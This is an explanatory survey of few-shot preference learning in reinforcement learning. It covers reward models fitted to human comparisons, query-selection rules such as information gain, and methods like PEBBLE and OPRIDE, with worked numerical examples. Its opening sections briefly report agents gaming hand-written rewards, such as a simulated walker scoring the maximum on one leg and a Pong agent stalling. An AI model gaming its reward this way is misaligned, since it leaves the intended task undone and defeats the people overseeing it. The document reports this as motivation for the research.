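# Few-shot preference learning in reinforcement learning: how few human comparisons can adapt a reward model to a new task

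## Learning a reward from comparisons, and how queries are counted

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, on a person's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. The person watches two short clips and picks one. A computer learns a scoring function from many such picks, and the agent practises against that function with only occasional further help from the person. Few-shot preference learning is the attempt to do this for a new task with a few dozen or a few hundred picks, whereas some methods have used tens of thousands. The same idea, applied to pieces of text instead of clips, became reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chat assistants such as ChatGPT.

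In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, at each step and takes an action. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that maps states to actions. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, which the reward function computes. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

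Writing a reward function is harder than it sounds. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, give the example of a robot opening a door. If the reward arrives only when the door is open, the robot has almost nothing to learn from, because at first it never opens the door. A reward that also gives partial credit has to combine the door's angle and the distance from hand to handle into one number, and agents often find ways to score highly without doing the task. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, saw a simulated two-legged walker reach the maximum score on a standard benchmark while using only one leg.

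A reward model replaces the hand-written formula with a learned function that maps a state and an action to a number. Researchers fit this function to human feedback, which can take several forms, such as demonstrations and comparisons. *PrefO2O* (2026) contrasts demonstrations, which need precise control of each action, with comparisons, which need only a relative judgement. For example, most people can see which of two attempts by a many-jointed robot went better, even though few could steer a body so unlike their own.

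Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, such as marks out of ten. To test whether perfect scores would work better than comparisons, they trained one reward model on the exact total reward of each clip and another on comparisons alone. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much that exact totals are hard to predict. On Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to a narrow range, neither method was consistently better. Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that scores and full rankings carry a stronger signal per answer, but they chose pairwise comparisons because these are the easiest for people to give.

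### The training loop

Researchers had already trained agents from comparisons, mostly on small problems with hand-picked features, before Christiano and colleagues used the method with deep neural networks. Most later work modifies their training loop.

1. The agent acts in its environment under its current policy and produces a stream of behaviour.
2. The program cuts short segments out of that stream and shows a person two of them as video clips, each one to two seconds long. The request to say which is better is a query.
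3. The person picks one clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". The program stores the two segments together with the answer, except that it leaves the "can't tell" pairs out of the data.
4. The program refits the reward model to the stored answers.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as it can, and the changed policy supplies new segments for the next queries.

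In the 2017 system these steps ran in parallel, so the agent did not have to wait while a contractor looked at clips. The contractors knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a sentence or two about the task and an instruction to choose the clip "in which better things happen", with some details for each robot or game. For a hopping robot, they judged movement to the right first and used height to break ties.

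The return from step 5 to step 1 is important because a query budget has to last through training. When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the beginning, the results were poor because the policy moved into situations that no early clip had shown, where the reward model was wrong. In Pong, a table-tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly.

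Clip length is also a compromise. The reward model learned more per query from longer clips, but less per frame. Very short clips wasted people's time because they needed a while to work out what they were looking at. Single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result.

### From answers to rewards

A person's answer says that one clip beats another. The reward model has to put out a number for every step. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians have long used to infer the strength of competitors from wins and losses. Write R(A) for the reward model's outputs added up over all the steps of segment A. The probability that the person prefers A to B is then

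P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose the summed rewards are 3 for A and 2 for B. Then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) is about 7.4. Dividing 20.1 by their sum, 27.5, gives 0.73, so the current reward model predicts about a 73% chance that the person will choose A.

Fitting means making such predictions agree with the stored answers. The usual measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss,

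loss = − ( y(A) × log P(A over B) + y(B) × log P(B over A) )

added up over all stored pairs. If the person chose A, y(A) is 1 and y(B) is 0; a tie makes both of them one half. In the example, a person who chose A leaves a loss of −log 0.73, or 0.31. A person who chose B leaves −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training changes the network's weights so as to shrink the total, which in the second case means lowering the summed reward of A, raising that of B, or both.

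Only the difference between the sums matters, so rewards of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73. Comparisons therefore can't determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the outputs to a standard average and spread. Each answer also carries little information, because it is a single choice between two clips that may each contain dozens of steps, and it doesn't show which steps made the difference. Hejna and Sadigh remark that learning a good reward function for a robot from a handful of noisy two-way answers "seems hopeless". If it is possible at all, most of the information has to come from somewhere other than the answers.

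The formula also rests on assumptions about people. It predicts almost no errors when one clip is far better than the other, but real people make mistakes on easy questions too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random one time in ten, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps any prediction at 0.95. The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of what happens in it. *SP3O* (2026) points out that most of the literature accepts this assumption, although people also weigh how a clip ends. For example, a robot hand that finishes next to the handle looks better than one that has drifted away from it, even if both earned the same reward along the way. Summing rewards nevertheless remains standard, and *UBP2* (2026) still fits the Bradley-Terry formula to summed rewards, using a limited number of queries.

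Nearly all later work also uses an ensemble of reward models. Christiano and colleagues trained three, each on its own random resample of the answers, and averaged their outputs. The spread of the models' predictions, called ensemble disagreement, gives a rough measure of uncertainty. When the spread is small, the answers collected so far are probably enough to determine the prediction, so researchers use ensemble disagreement to decide what to ask next.

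The other component is the algorithm in step 5. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn only from the current policy's fresh behaviour, because those work better when the reward keeps changing, but they need a great deal of practice. Much later work uses soft actor-critic, which trains one network to estimate how much reward an action will lead to and another to choose actions, with a bonus for keeping the choices varied. Soft actor-critic can also learn from old experience, stored in a replay buffer. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, and *PEBBLE* became influential partly because it offered a simple remedy, called relabelling, which is to recompute them all. The combination is still in use. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) trains a simulated robot arm with soft actor-critic and a fixed number of comparisons per round, though a model that reads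 images and text now gives the answers.

### What the 2017 experiments cost

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, always hiding the true reward from the agent. Each robot task took 700 human queries. With 700 answers from a program that knew the true reward, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on every robot task, and with 1,400 they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. On one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers clearly worked better than the program's, apparently because people had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to help the agent learn.

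Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human queries per game, the agents learned a good deal on most of the games but matched ordinary reinforcement learning on only some. Agents trained on human answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer computer-generated answers. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

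People judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. In the Atari experiments, they compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, or 275,000 steps, which is a little over 0.5% of the 50 million steps each agent took. People took three to five seconds per answer on average, and between half an hour and five hours per task. The team also taught a hopping robot to do backflips with 900 queries in under an hour, though nobody had a reward function for that task. These human results deserve some caution because each came from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the answers on two of the robot tasks.

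Reducing the number of queries still matters for harder tasks. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 in wages, against $25 for computing, and concluded that further savings would bring diminishing returns. But Hejna and Sadigh count 25,000 queries for *PEBBLE* to learn to open a drawer with a robot arm, and up to 50,000 for some similar tasks. At four seconds an answer, the drawer task would take a person about 28 hours.

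### Simulated teachers and test suites

A simulated teacher, rather than a person, compared those 25,000 pairs. This program sums the true reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the higher total. Most results in the field rely on such programs because they answer immediately and because having the true reward lets researchers measure exactly how well the trained agent performs.

A teacher that never errs is unlike a person. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that uses simulated teachers with specific faults. One chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it often gets close calls wrong. Another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A third is short-sighted and discounts the earlier part of the clip, so a step twenty steps before the end counts about an eighth as much as the last one. A fourth calls a tie when the clips' reward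 sums are close, and a fifth skips the query when neither clip contains anything worth rewarding. The benchmark changes one of these settings at a time to show the effect of each, though a real person presumably has several of the faults at once.

The tasks come mostly from two collections of simulated environments. The DeepMind Control Suite includes walking and running tasks as well as simpler ones, such as moving a two-joint arm to a target. Meta-World consists of 50 manipulation tasks, including opening drawers, pushing objects and pressing buttons. According to *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), all 50 use the same type of robot arm, while the positions of objects and goals vary. The shared arm makes Meta-World attractive for few-shot work, because what a reward model learns from window tasks may carry over to door tasks.

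### What counts as few

Hejna and Sadigh define the few-shot problem as learning a policy for a new task with as few user queries as possible, given data from earlier tasks. They measure progress toward this goal by comparing their results with those of soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Similarly, *B-Pref* divides the return of the preference-trained agent by the return of an agent trained on the true reward, so a value of 1 means the returns are equal. On Meta-World tasks, researchers usually report how often the robot succeeds.

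"How few" here means the number of queries about the new task that an agent needs to match an agent trained on the true reward. The query budget is the total number of queries the experimenters allow for that task. An agent that learns from preferences can outperform the true-reward agent, as the Ant result shows. For a backflip there is no true-reward agent to compare against, so somebody has to watch the videos and judge.

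The same query budget can require different amounts of human work. Hejna and Sadigh count skipped queries in the budget, which is stricter and fairer because a person has watched both clips before skipping. The type of feedback also matters. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes that a person must assess 200 stretches of behaviour to make 100 comparisons, but only 100 to give 100 ratings. *LEMUR* (2026) provides an example of a realistic human budget today. Each teacher answered 200 queries in eight sessions of 25, choosing between looping 50-step videos with the option to call a tie or skip.

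The count also leaves out any data the agent had before the first query. *OPRIDE* (2026) uses a budget of 10 queries, but for each Meta-World task it starts with 1,000 stored trajectories, generated by noisy versions of a program written for that task. Answers about earlier tasks are not counted either. Leaving out such data is reasonable if they already exist or serve many new tasks, but it makes a method look more efficient than it is if someone has to collect them specifically for the new task.

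Researchers have tried to reduce the number of queries in four ways. Some methods choose pairs whose answers the reward model cannot yet predict. Others get more from each answer by reusing old experience, exploring before the first query, and guessing the labels of pairs that nobody has judged. A third group transfers knowledge from earlier tasks or other people, so that the new answers only have to adjust a reward model that is already nearly right. A fourth group uses models pretrained on large amounts of text and images to do most of the judging in the person's place.

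## Choosing more informative questions

A query has two possible answers, so one answer carries at most one bit of information. Most answers carry less, because the reward model can already predict them better than chance. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) expect each answer to provide even less information as learning continues.

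Comparisons between randomly generated clips can reveal little about what a person wants. When Bıyık and colleagues generated behaviour from random actions, a simulated car mostly moved slightly forward and backward, and a robot that was supposed to knock a falling capsule into a basket usually missed it. Comparing two misses reveals almost nothing about which basket the person wants the capsule in. Researchers who favour active querying, which selects each query by how informative its answer is expected to be, conclude that random questions waste much of the query budget. Their argument is plausible, but experiments comparing active querying with random questions have had mixed results. The main difficulty is estimating how informative an answer will be before the person gives it.

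### What an answer is worth

An answer is worth something if it leads the agent to behave better. Suppose a robot can take a left or a right route, and two reward functions are equally plausible. Under one of them the left route earns 10 and the right route 4, and under the other it is the reverse. Without asking, the robot expects 7 whichever way it goes. If a reliable answer tells it which reward function is the true one, it expects 10, so the question is worth 3. A question about some detail that wouldn't change the route is worth nothing, however uncertain the detail is. In general,

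value of asking = Σ P(answer) × V(after that answer) − V(without asking)

where the sum runs over the possible answers and V is the return that the agent can expect from its best policy given what it knows. This quantity is the expected value of information.

Nobody can compute a query's expected value of information exactly for a realistic task. To find the best policy after each possible answer, a program would have to refit the reward model and train a new policy each time. With 1,000 candidate pairs and two possible answers to each, that means 2,000 training runs before the person sees a clip. A query's value also depends on which queries will follow it. Christiano and colleagues wrote that queries should ideally be chosen by expected value of information, but they left this to future work. They used ensemble disagreement instead, which they called "a crude approximation" and which made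 performance worse on some of their tasks.

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) gets closer to the ideal by using a family of networks that estimate the return from each action for every task the person might have in mind. The robot can therefore work out how an answer would affect its next action without retraining. This shortcut introduces two opposing errors. Averaging the estimates across tasks is too optimistic when the tasks call for different actions later on, because each estimate assumes that the robot will then follow the right policy. The calculation is also too pessimistic about what the robot can still learn, because it assumes that the robot will ask nothing more during the current attempt.

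Instead of measuring return, most methods estimate how much an answer would reveal about the reward function. Finding the best sequence of questions is still NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Researchers therefore use a greedy method, which picks the best single query each time. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a greedy method based on information gain, a measure explained below, needs at most about 2.3 times as many queries as the best possible sequence to get 90% of that sequence's information. The proof ignores sampling errors and assumes a finite set of candidate queries.

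### Cutting down the possible rewards

The earliest of these selection rules relied on very simple reward functions. In a linear reward, a few features chosen by hand describe a whole clip, for example a car's average speed and its distance from the nearest other car. The reward is a weighted sum of the features,

R(A) = w₁φ₁(A) + w₂φ₂(A) + …

so learning what the person wants means learning a handful of weights. Each set of weights w is a hypothesis about the person. The program starts with a probability for every hypothesis and updates it after each answer by Bayes' rule, P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w). Hypotheses that predicted the answer gain probability, and hypotheses that predicted the opposite lose it.

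Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose the query expected to remove the most probability, or "volume", from the set of hypotheses. Let p be the probability that one hypothesis gives to the person preferring A to B, and let p̄ be the average of p over all hypotheses. For a choice between two clips, the rule picks the pair with the largest

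volume removed = 1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)²

This is highest, at 0.5, when p̄ is 0.5. Either answer then removes half of the volume, as in a binary search. Sadigh and colleagues proved a limit on how many queries their method needs to converge. In a driving simulation, it found the desired reward faster than both methods that chose queries without considering how informative they were and methods that couldn't construct new clips for their queries.

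Bıyık, Palan and colleagues showed two years later that this rule has a serious flaw. If A and B are the same clip, p = 0.5 under every hypothesis, so p̄ is 0.5 and the score is the highest possible. Maximizing the score would therefore mean asking people to choose between two identical clips. The rule had worked in practice only because the search for the best query tended to stop at other pairs that scored nearly as well. It also favours pairs of different clips that people can barely tell apart. In the researchers' example, a household robot must learn how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. To cut that range in half, it would ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better.

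### Coin flips and real disagreement

A numerical example shows the flaw. Suppose an ensemble of three reward models, all equally credible so far, predicts the probability that the person prefers A in each of two pairs. All three models predict 0.5 for the coin-flip pair, but they predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for the split pair. The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs.

Answer entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is on average:

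h(p̄) = −p̄ log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − p̄)

Answer entropy is 1 bit for both pairs, because h(0.5) = 1. Volume removal also depends only on p̄, so with two clips to choose from, it always ranks pairs in the same order as answer entropy.

Ensemble disagreement uses the separate predictions. Its standard deviation is 0 for the coin-flip pair and 0.33 for the split pair.

Information gain subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the program already knew which reward model was right:

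information gain = h(p̄) − average of h(p)

For the coin-flip pair, each model's own entropy is 1 bit, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. For the split pair, the entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47, which average 0.65, so the gain is about 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits.

| Pair | Predictions that A wins | Answer entropy (bits) | Volume removed | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
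| Coin-flip | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Split | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Mild split | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Lopsided | 0.79, 0.89, 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Bayes' rule shows where the 0.35 bits come from. Before the query, each model has a probability of one third. If the person prefers A in the split pair, the probabilities become 7%, 33% and 60%, and the uncertainty about which model is right drops from 1.58 bits to 1.23. If the person prefers A in the coin-flip pair, all three models gave that answer the same probability, so each keeps its probability of one third. The answer was impossible to predict only because the person liked both clips equally and chose at random. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) likewise notes that, with linear rewards, any set of weights would explain the response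 to such a query equally well.

Disagreement and information gain often select the same pairs, but not always. The mild split and the lopsided pair have the same spread of predictions, yet an answer about the lopsided pair gives three times as much information. One model gives a probability close to 0 or 1 for that pair, so an unexpected answer would be strong evidence against that model. The measure of disagreement also matters. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses v(1 − v), where v is the share of models that predict A will be preferred. Two models that give A probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 then have the maximum disagreement, although both are predicting roughly a coin flip.

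Information gain also favours questions that are easy for people to answer, without needing an extra term for easiness. It subtracts a term that is large when the person would hesitate whatever their preferences are, so the highest scores go to pairs where the program is unsure of the answer but the person would be sure. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, using 100 randomly drawn sets of true weights for each task and a pool of 500,000 candidate pairs. Information gain found the true weights faster on all four, and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. The researchers then tested 15 questions from each method with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Participants found the information-gain questions easier and, on the simulated tasks, preferred the behaviour learned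 from them. The method assumes a formula for how people make mistakes, and it will misjudge which questions are easy if that formula is wrong.

The same calculation can show when to stop. If the time each query takes is expressed in the same units as information, the program subtracts it from the information gained and stops once no remaining query has a positive net gain. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this is the best time to stop, given how the person's time is valued. Someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of the person's attention is worth, because the proof takes that value as given.

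A cruder approach is to watch the agent's progress and ask only when it stalls. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated robot arm, using corrections to its actions instead of comparisons. By the end of training, the arm always succeeded, with half as many requests as a version that asked constantly. An arm that asked at random moments did equally well with slightly fewer requests. The researchers attributed this to the task being easy.

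If the program chooses one query at a time, the person has to wait while it updates its reward estimate and searches for the next pair. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, reduced the wait by choosing several queries at once. A batch method needs some way to keep its queries different from each other, because the highest-scoring pairs may all provide nearly the same information.

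### Simple rewards or neural networks

Choosing informative questions takes little computation when the reward is linear, because a program can draw 100 plausible sets of weights and use the same 100 to score every candidate pair. But many preferences aren't linear in any short list of features. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues built a version of mini-golf to show how a linear reward can fail. A robot arm hit a ball towards eight targets and could vary only the speed and angle of the shot. Each person secretly gave the targets different scores. A linear reward can favour faster or slower shots, and shots further left or right, so its best shot is always near a corner of the range. No set of weights can represent a preference for a target in the middle.

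Their alternative is a Gaussian process, which puts probabilities on whole functions instead of on a few weights. It starts from the assumption that clips with similar features earn similar rewards. Each answer changes the estimated rewards of the two clips and, more weakly, those of clips that resemble them. The program keeps an estimate of every clip's reward together with a measure of its uncertainty, and from these it can compute information gain directly. Let d be the difference between the estimated rewards of A and B, g the variance of that difference, and σ the size of the random error in the person's judgement. Then

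information gain ≈ h(Φ(d / √(2σ² + g))) − √(c / (c + 2g)) × exp(−d² / (c + 2g))

where c = π ln(2) σ², and Φ turns a difference in reward into a probability, the job that the Bradley-Terry formula does elsewhere. The part before the minus sign is the answer entropy, and the rest approximates the person's own uncertainty. For two identical clips d and g are both 0, each part is 1, and the gain is 0. If the estimates are equal but the difference is very uncertain, say g = 10 with σ = 1, the gain is about 0.69 bits.

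Ten people taught the robot mini-golf. Each answered 15 queries for each of three methods, plus 5 test queries. The Gaussian process with chosen queries predicted 74% of the test answers, while the Gaussian process with random queries and the linear reward with chosen queries each predicted 62%. Each person then rated the best shot that each method had found, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 6.9 for the Gaussian process with chosen queries, 5.1 for the Gaussian process with random queries and 3.4 for the linear reward. The accuracies are rough because there were only 50 test answers, but the ratings suggest that well-chosen questions can't make up for a reward function that can't represent what the person wants.

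In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear method learned faster than the more flexible Gaussian process, which caught up only later. Gaussian processes also become slow when clips have many features or when there are many answers, so someone still has to pick a short list of features by hand.

Neural networks remove that restriction because they can learn their own features from raw states. But they have thousands or millions of weights, too many to track a probability for every combination. Using an ensemble of a few networks instead takes less computation, and *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* uses one to estimate both information gain and disagreement. It also tries dropout, which produces varied predictions from a single network by switching off random parts of it. These estimates depend on which networks are sampled. If they all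 make the same mistake, the estimated information gain and disagreement are both zero, and the program never selects the question that would correct it.

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) train a single neural reward model as usual, then estimate the uncertainty in only its last layer, which has about 512 weights in their language-model experiment. They use a Laplace approximation, which measures how sharply the loss rises as each weight moves away from its trained value. If the loss hardly changes, the answers so far provide little information about that weight, and its uncertainty is large.

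The program uses this uncertainty to pick two candidates for the person to compare. It draws one plausible reward function at random and takes the candidate that scores highest under it. It then picks the second candidate using a weighted mix of two scores, one that favours strong candidates and one that favours candidates whose chance of losing to the first is most uncertain. The weight α ranges from 0, where only uncertainty counts, to 1, where only strength counts.

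Cercola and colleagues first compared their method with a Gaussian-process method on a standard test function whose optimum lies in a narrow, curved valley. With two inputs, their method's final error was 44% lower on average. With ten inputs, the size of problem it was designed for, their method completed all 4,000 queries, while the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650.

The results on text are weaker. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and used another reward model in place of people to answer the queries. After 1,400 queries, the best setting of α predicted 59.7% of held-out preferences, against 56.1% when the program compared two randomly sampled responses. After 3,500 queries, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. Guessing would get 50%. The larger gap comes from a single run in which the random baseline did worse than it had after 1,400 queries,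 so much of the gap may be noise. The researchers also tried five settings of α and reported the best one, which changed from 0.5 in the first experiment to 1 in the second. All five settings beat the baseline in both experiments, which is better evidence than the headline gains of 6% and 14%. The study measured only how well the reward model predicted answers, not whether the language model improved.

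### Asking only what could change the behaviour

Information gain weights every fact about the reward equally. In the route example, though, a question was worth asking only if the answer could change the route. Similarly, a robot learning to push a block needs to know that pushing is better than waving its arm in the air, but not exactly how bad waving is.

*OPRIDE*, the method that works with ten queries and a fixed set of stored behaviour, builds this idea into its selection rule. For each reward model in an ensemble, it also trains a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a given situation. It then looks for the two stored trajectories, A and B, and the two value functions, V₁ and V₂, that give the largest

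| (V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B)) |

If V₁ puts A at 8 and B at 5, while V₂ puts A at 4 and B at 7, the result is (8 − 4) − (5 − 7) = 6. V₁ favours A and V₂ favours B, so the person's answer will count against one of them. If V₂ were 3 points lower than V₁ everywhere, the result would be 0, which is right because comparisons can't determine the zero point of a reward. The method retrains the value functions after every answer. This is practical because it uses stored data and only ten queries, but it would be far too slow if the agent had to practise afresh each time.

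*OPRIDE* also changes how the final policy learns. It discounts future rewards more heavily where the value functions disagree most, so that the policy relies less on doubtful predictions about the distant future. With both parts, *OPRIDE* averaged 65.3 on ten Meta-World tasks, where scores near 100 are very good. IDRL, an earlier method based on information, averaged 57.0, and a method based on ensemble disagreement averaged 30.4. On a set of maze tasks, the three methods averaged 56.8, 52.8 and 27.1, respectively. On a lever-pulling task, however, the disagreement method scored 63.2 and *OPRIDE* scored 51.8.

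A further test on seven tasks kept the discounting fixed and varied only how the program chose its queries. *OPRIDE*'s rule averaged about 83, compared with 57 for ensemble disagreement and 58 for random queries. Most of the advantage came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, where the other rules scored below 30 and *OPRIDE* scored nearly 80. All three rules scored within five points of each other on reaching for a target.

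These scores overstate how much an agent can learn from ten answers. An agent that learns from stored behaviour tends to stay close to it, so it can do well even with a useless reward. When the researchers set every reward to zero, the agent scored 57.5 on the pushing task, against 59.1 with *OPRIDE*. On a soccer task, an agent trained on the reverse of the true reward scored 44.0, against 45.4 with *OPRIDE*. The sweeping task is better evidence that the answers helped, since the score rose from 29.0 with zero reward to 78.5 with *OPRIDE*.

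### Aiming at what the person taught badly

Every rule so far relies on the program's current estimate of the person's preferences, and will choose poor questions if that estimate is confidently wrong. This can easily happen when the program first learns from demonstrations. Someone demonstrating how to carry a cup of coffee may keep it away from a laptop but ignore how close it passes to another person. A program that assumes the demonstrations show everything the person cares about will infer that personal space doesn't matter, and will use its first queries to correct that mistake.

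Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, correct the beliefs before asking anything. They return to linear rewards and to the information-gain formula from *Asking Easy Questions*. Their program first sorts the features into three groups, using an earlier method that looks at how much each feature varied in the demonstrations, together with a language model that judges which features are irrelevant to the task. It then edits its starting beliefs:

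- For well-taught features, such as the distance to the laptop, it keeps what the demonstrations taught.
- For badly taught features, such as the distance to the person, it discards what the demonstrations taught and treats every weight as equally likely.
- For irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table, it assumes a weight close to zero.

Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty is about the badly taught features, so the information-gain formula selects pairs of clips that differ in those features. The program can also show the person which feature to focus on when comparing the clips.

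The researchers tested the edited beliefs on two simulated tasks, carrying a kitchen utensil and carrying coffee, with ten demonstrations each and one or two badly taught features. They measured the true reward of the clips that the learned weights ranked highest. Across 20 combinations of task and badly taught features, the method beat standard information gain by 13.0% on average after 5 queries and by 11.3% after 10. These averages are a better guide to what a user could expect than the study's headline figure of 30.8%, which is the largest gap in any combination at any point. That gap occurred after 4 queries on the utensil task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

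Twelve people then answered ten queries on each of two versions of the coffee task, under four conditions. The edited beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and the two together worked best. Participants also found the queries easier to answer when they came with an explanation. However, the demonstrations were simulated, and the researchers gave the program the correct list of badly taught features and told participants what the robot should prioritize. The experiment therefore shows that the questions help when the list is correct, but it doesn't test how well badly taught features can be identified from real people's teaching. In the simulations, wrongly listing a well-taught feature as badly taught made the robot worse at the start, because the program discarded good information and had to use queries to recover it.

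Explanations can also narrow the person's attention too much. In the simulations with one badly taught feature, explanations helped for the first few queries and then made the learned reward worse, because answers about that feature alone don't show how to weigh it against the others. One participant was also unsure how much to prioritize the feature over everything else. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when to do so or whether changing it midway would confuse people.

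## Getting more from each answer: relabelling, exploration and unlabelled data

A well-chosen query is partly wasted if the agent makes poor use of the answer. In the 2017 training loop, the reward model learned only from the judged clips, which were less than 1% of the agent's experience. The policy learned only from its latest behaviour, and the earliest clips showed an untrained agent moving more or less at random. Changing any of this could save queries without changing how the program picks them.

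*PEBBLE* is the best-known attempt to get more from each answer. Its tests give some support to this approach: better use of stored experience brought a large gain on the hardest walking task, while picking uncertain pairs brought no extra gain on the easier tasks.

### How PEBBLE works

*PEBBLE* starts with 10,000 steps of exploration, before anyone answers a query. During this phase the agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

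exploration reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest state in the replay buffer)

Suppose a robot's state is a single number, the buffer already holds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and k is 1. A new state of 0.25 is 0.05 from its nearest neighbour, so its reward is log 0.05, or about −3.0. A new state of 0.9 is 0.6 away, so its reward is log 0.6, or about −0.5, and the agent learns to prefer it. The formula comes from statistics, where averaging these log distances estimates entropy, which here means how widely the visited states are spread. The program also divides the reward by a running measure of its spread to keep the scale steady.

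By the end of this phase the agent can move in many different ways, though none of them is aimed at the task. A person comparing two of these clips has something to judge. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It draws pairs of segments from the replay buffer and puts them to the teacher. On the walking and running tasks, this happens every 20,000 steps.
2. It refits an ensemble of three reward models to all the answers so far.
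3. It recomputes the reward of every stored transition, a transition being one step's state, action and next state.
4. It trains the policy with soft actor-critic on the replay buffer, while the agent adds new experience.

With a budget of 1,400 queries, a two-legged walker gets 140 in each of ten sessions, and a four-legged robot called Quadruped gets 70 in each of twenty.

### Why stored rewards go stale

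Soft actor-critic can reuse old experience because its value network learns from one transition at a time. For each transition, training moves the network's estimate towards

target = reward + 0.99 × estimated value of the next state

leaving aside the bonus for varied actions. The reward in this formula is whatever number the replay buffer holds. If the reward model changes and the number doesn't, the network trains on an opinion that the reward model no longer supports.

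Suppose a robot hand moves sideways past a drawer handle. An early reward model, fitted to a few answers that favoured being near the handle, gives this transition a reward of 0.6. Later answers favour pulling the handle, and the refitted model gives the same transition −0.4. If the next state has an estimated value of 5 and the discount factor is 0.99, the old target is 0.6 + 4.95 = 5.55 and the new one is 4.55. Without relabelling, training on the old transition still moves the estimate towards 5.55, while training on new copies of the same movement moves it towards 4.55. These errors accumulate over time steps, so if the stored reward were 1 too high at every step, the estimated value would be 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 too high.

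Relabelling replaces the 0.6 with −0.4. This is valid because only the reward depended on the person's answers, and the record of where the hand was, how it moved and where it ended up is still accurate. Each new batch of answers therefore changes the rewards for all the agent's past steps, including the 10,000 it took before the first query. Relabelling takes some computation but no extra queries.

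The 2017 method had no stale rewards because it learned only from fresh behaviour. This requires extra practice, which Lee and colleagues argue also wastes answers. The queries are spread over the practice, so when an agent improves slowly, more of them are about clips of mediocre behaviour.

Relabelling applies the newest reward model's errors, as well as its corrections, to the whole buffer, so it can't repair a reward model that is wrong. The value network also has to adjust each time the rewards change, because its estimate of the next state's value still reflects the old rewards.

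### What PEBBLE saved

Lee and colleagues compared *PEBBLE* with Preference PPO, their version of the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm, which learns only from the agent's latest behaviour. On three locomotion tasks, a simulated teacher answered 1,400, 700 or 400 queries for *PEBBLE* and 2,100 or 1,400 for Preference PPO. With 1,400 queries, *PEBBLE* performed as well as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Preference PPO didn't match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 queries.

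Each method had to match a different agent trained on the true reward, which fairly separates learning the reward from learning the policy. But the two methods still differ in several ways. Preference PPO improved on Walker and Quadruped when given the same exploration phase, so part of *PEBBLE*'s lead came from exploration and would carry over to other algorithms.

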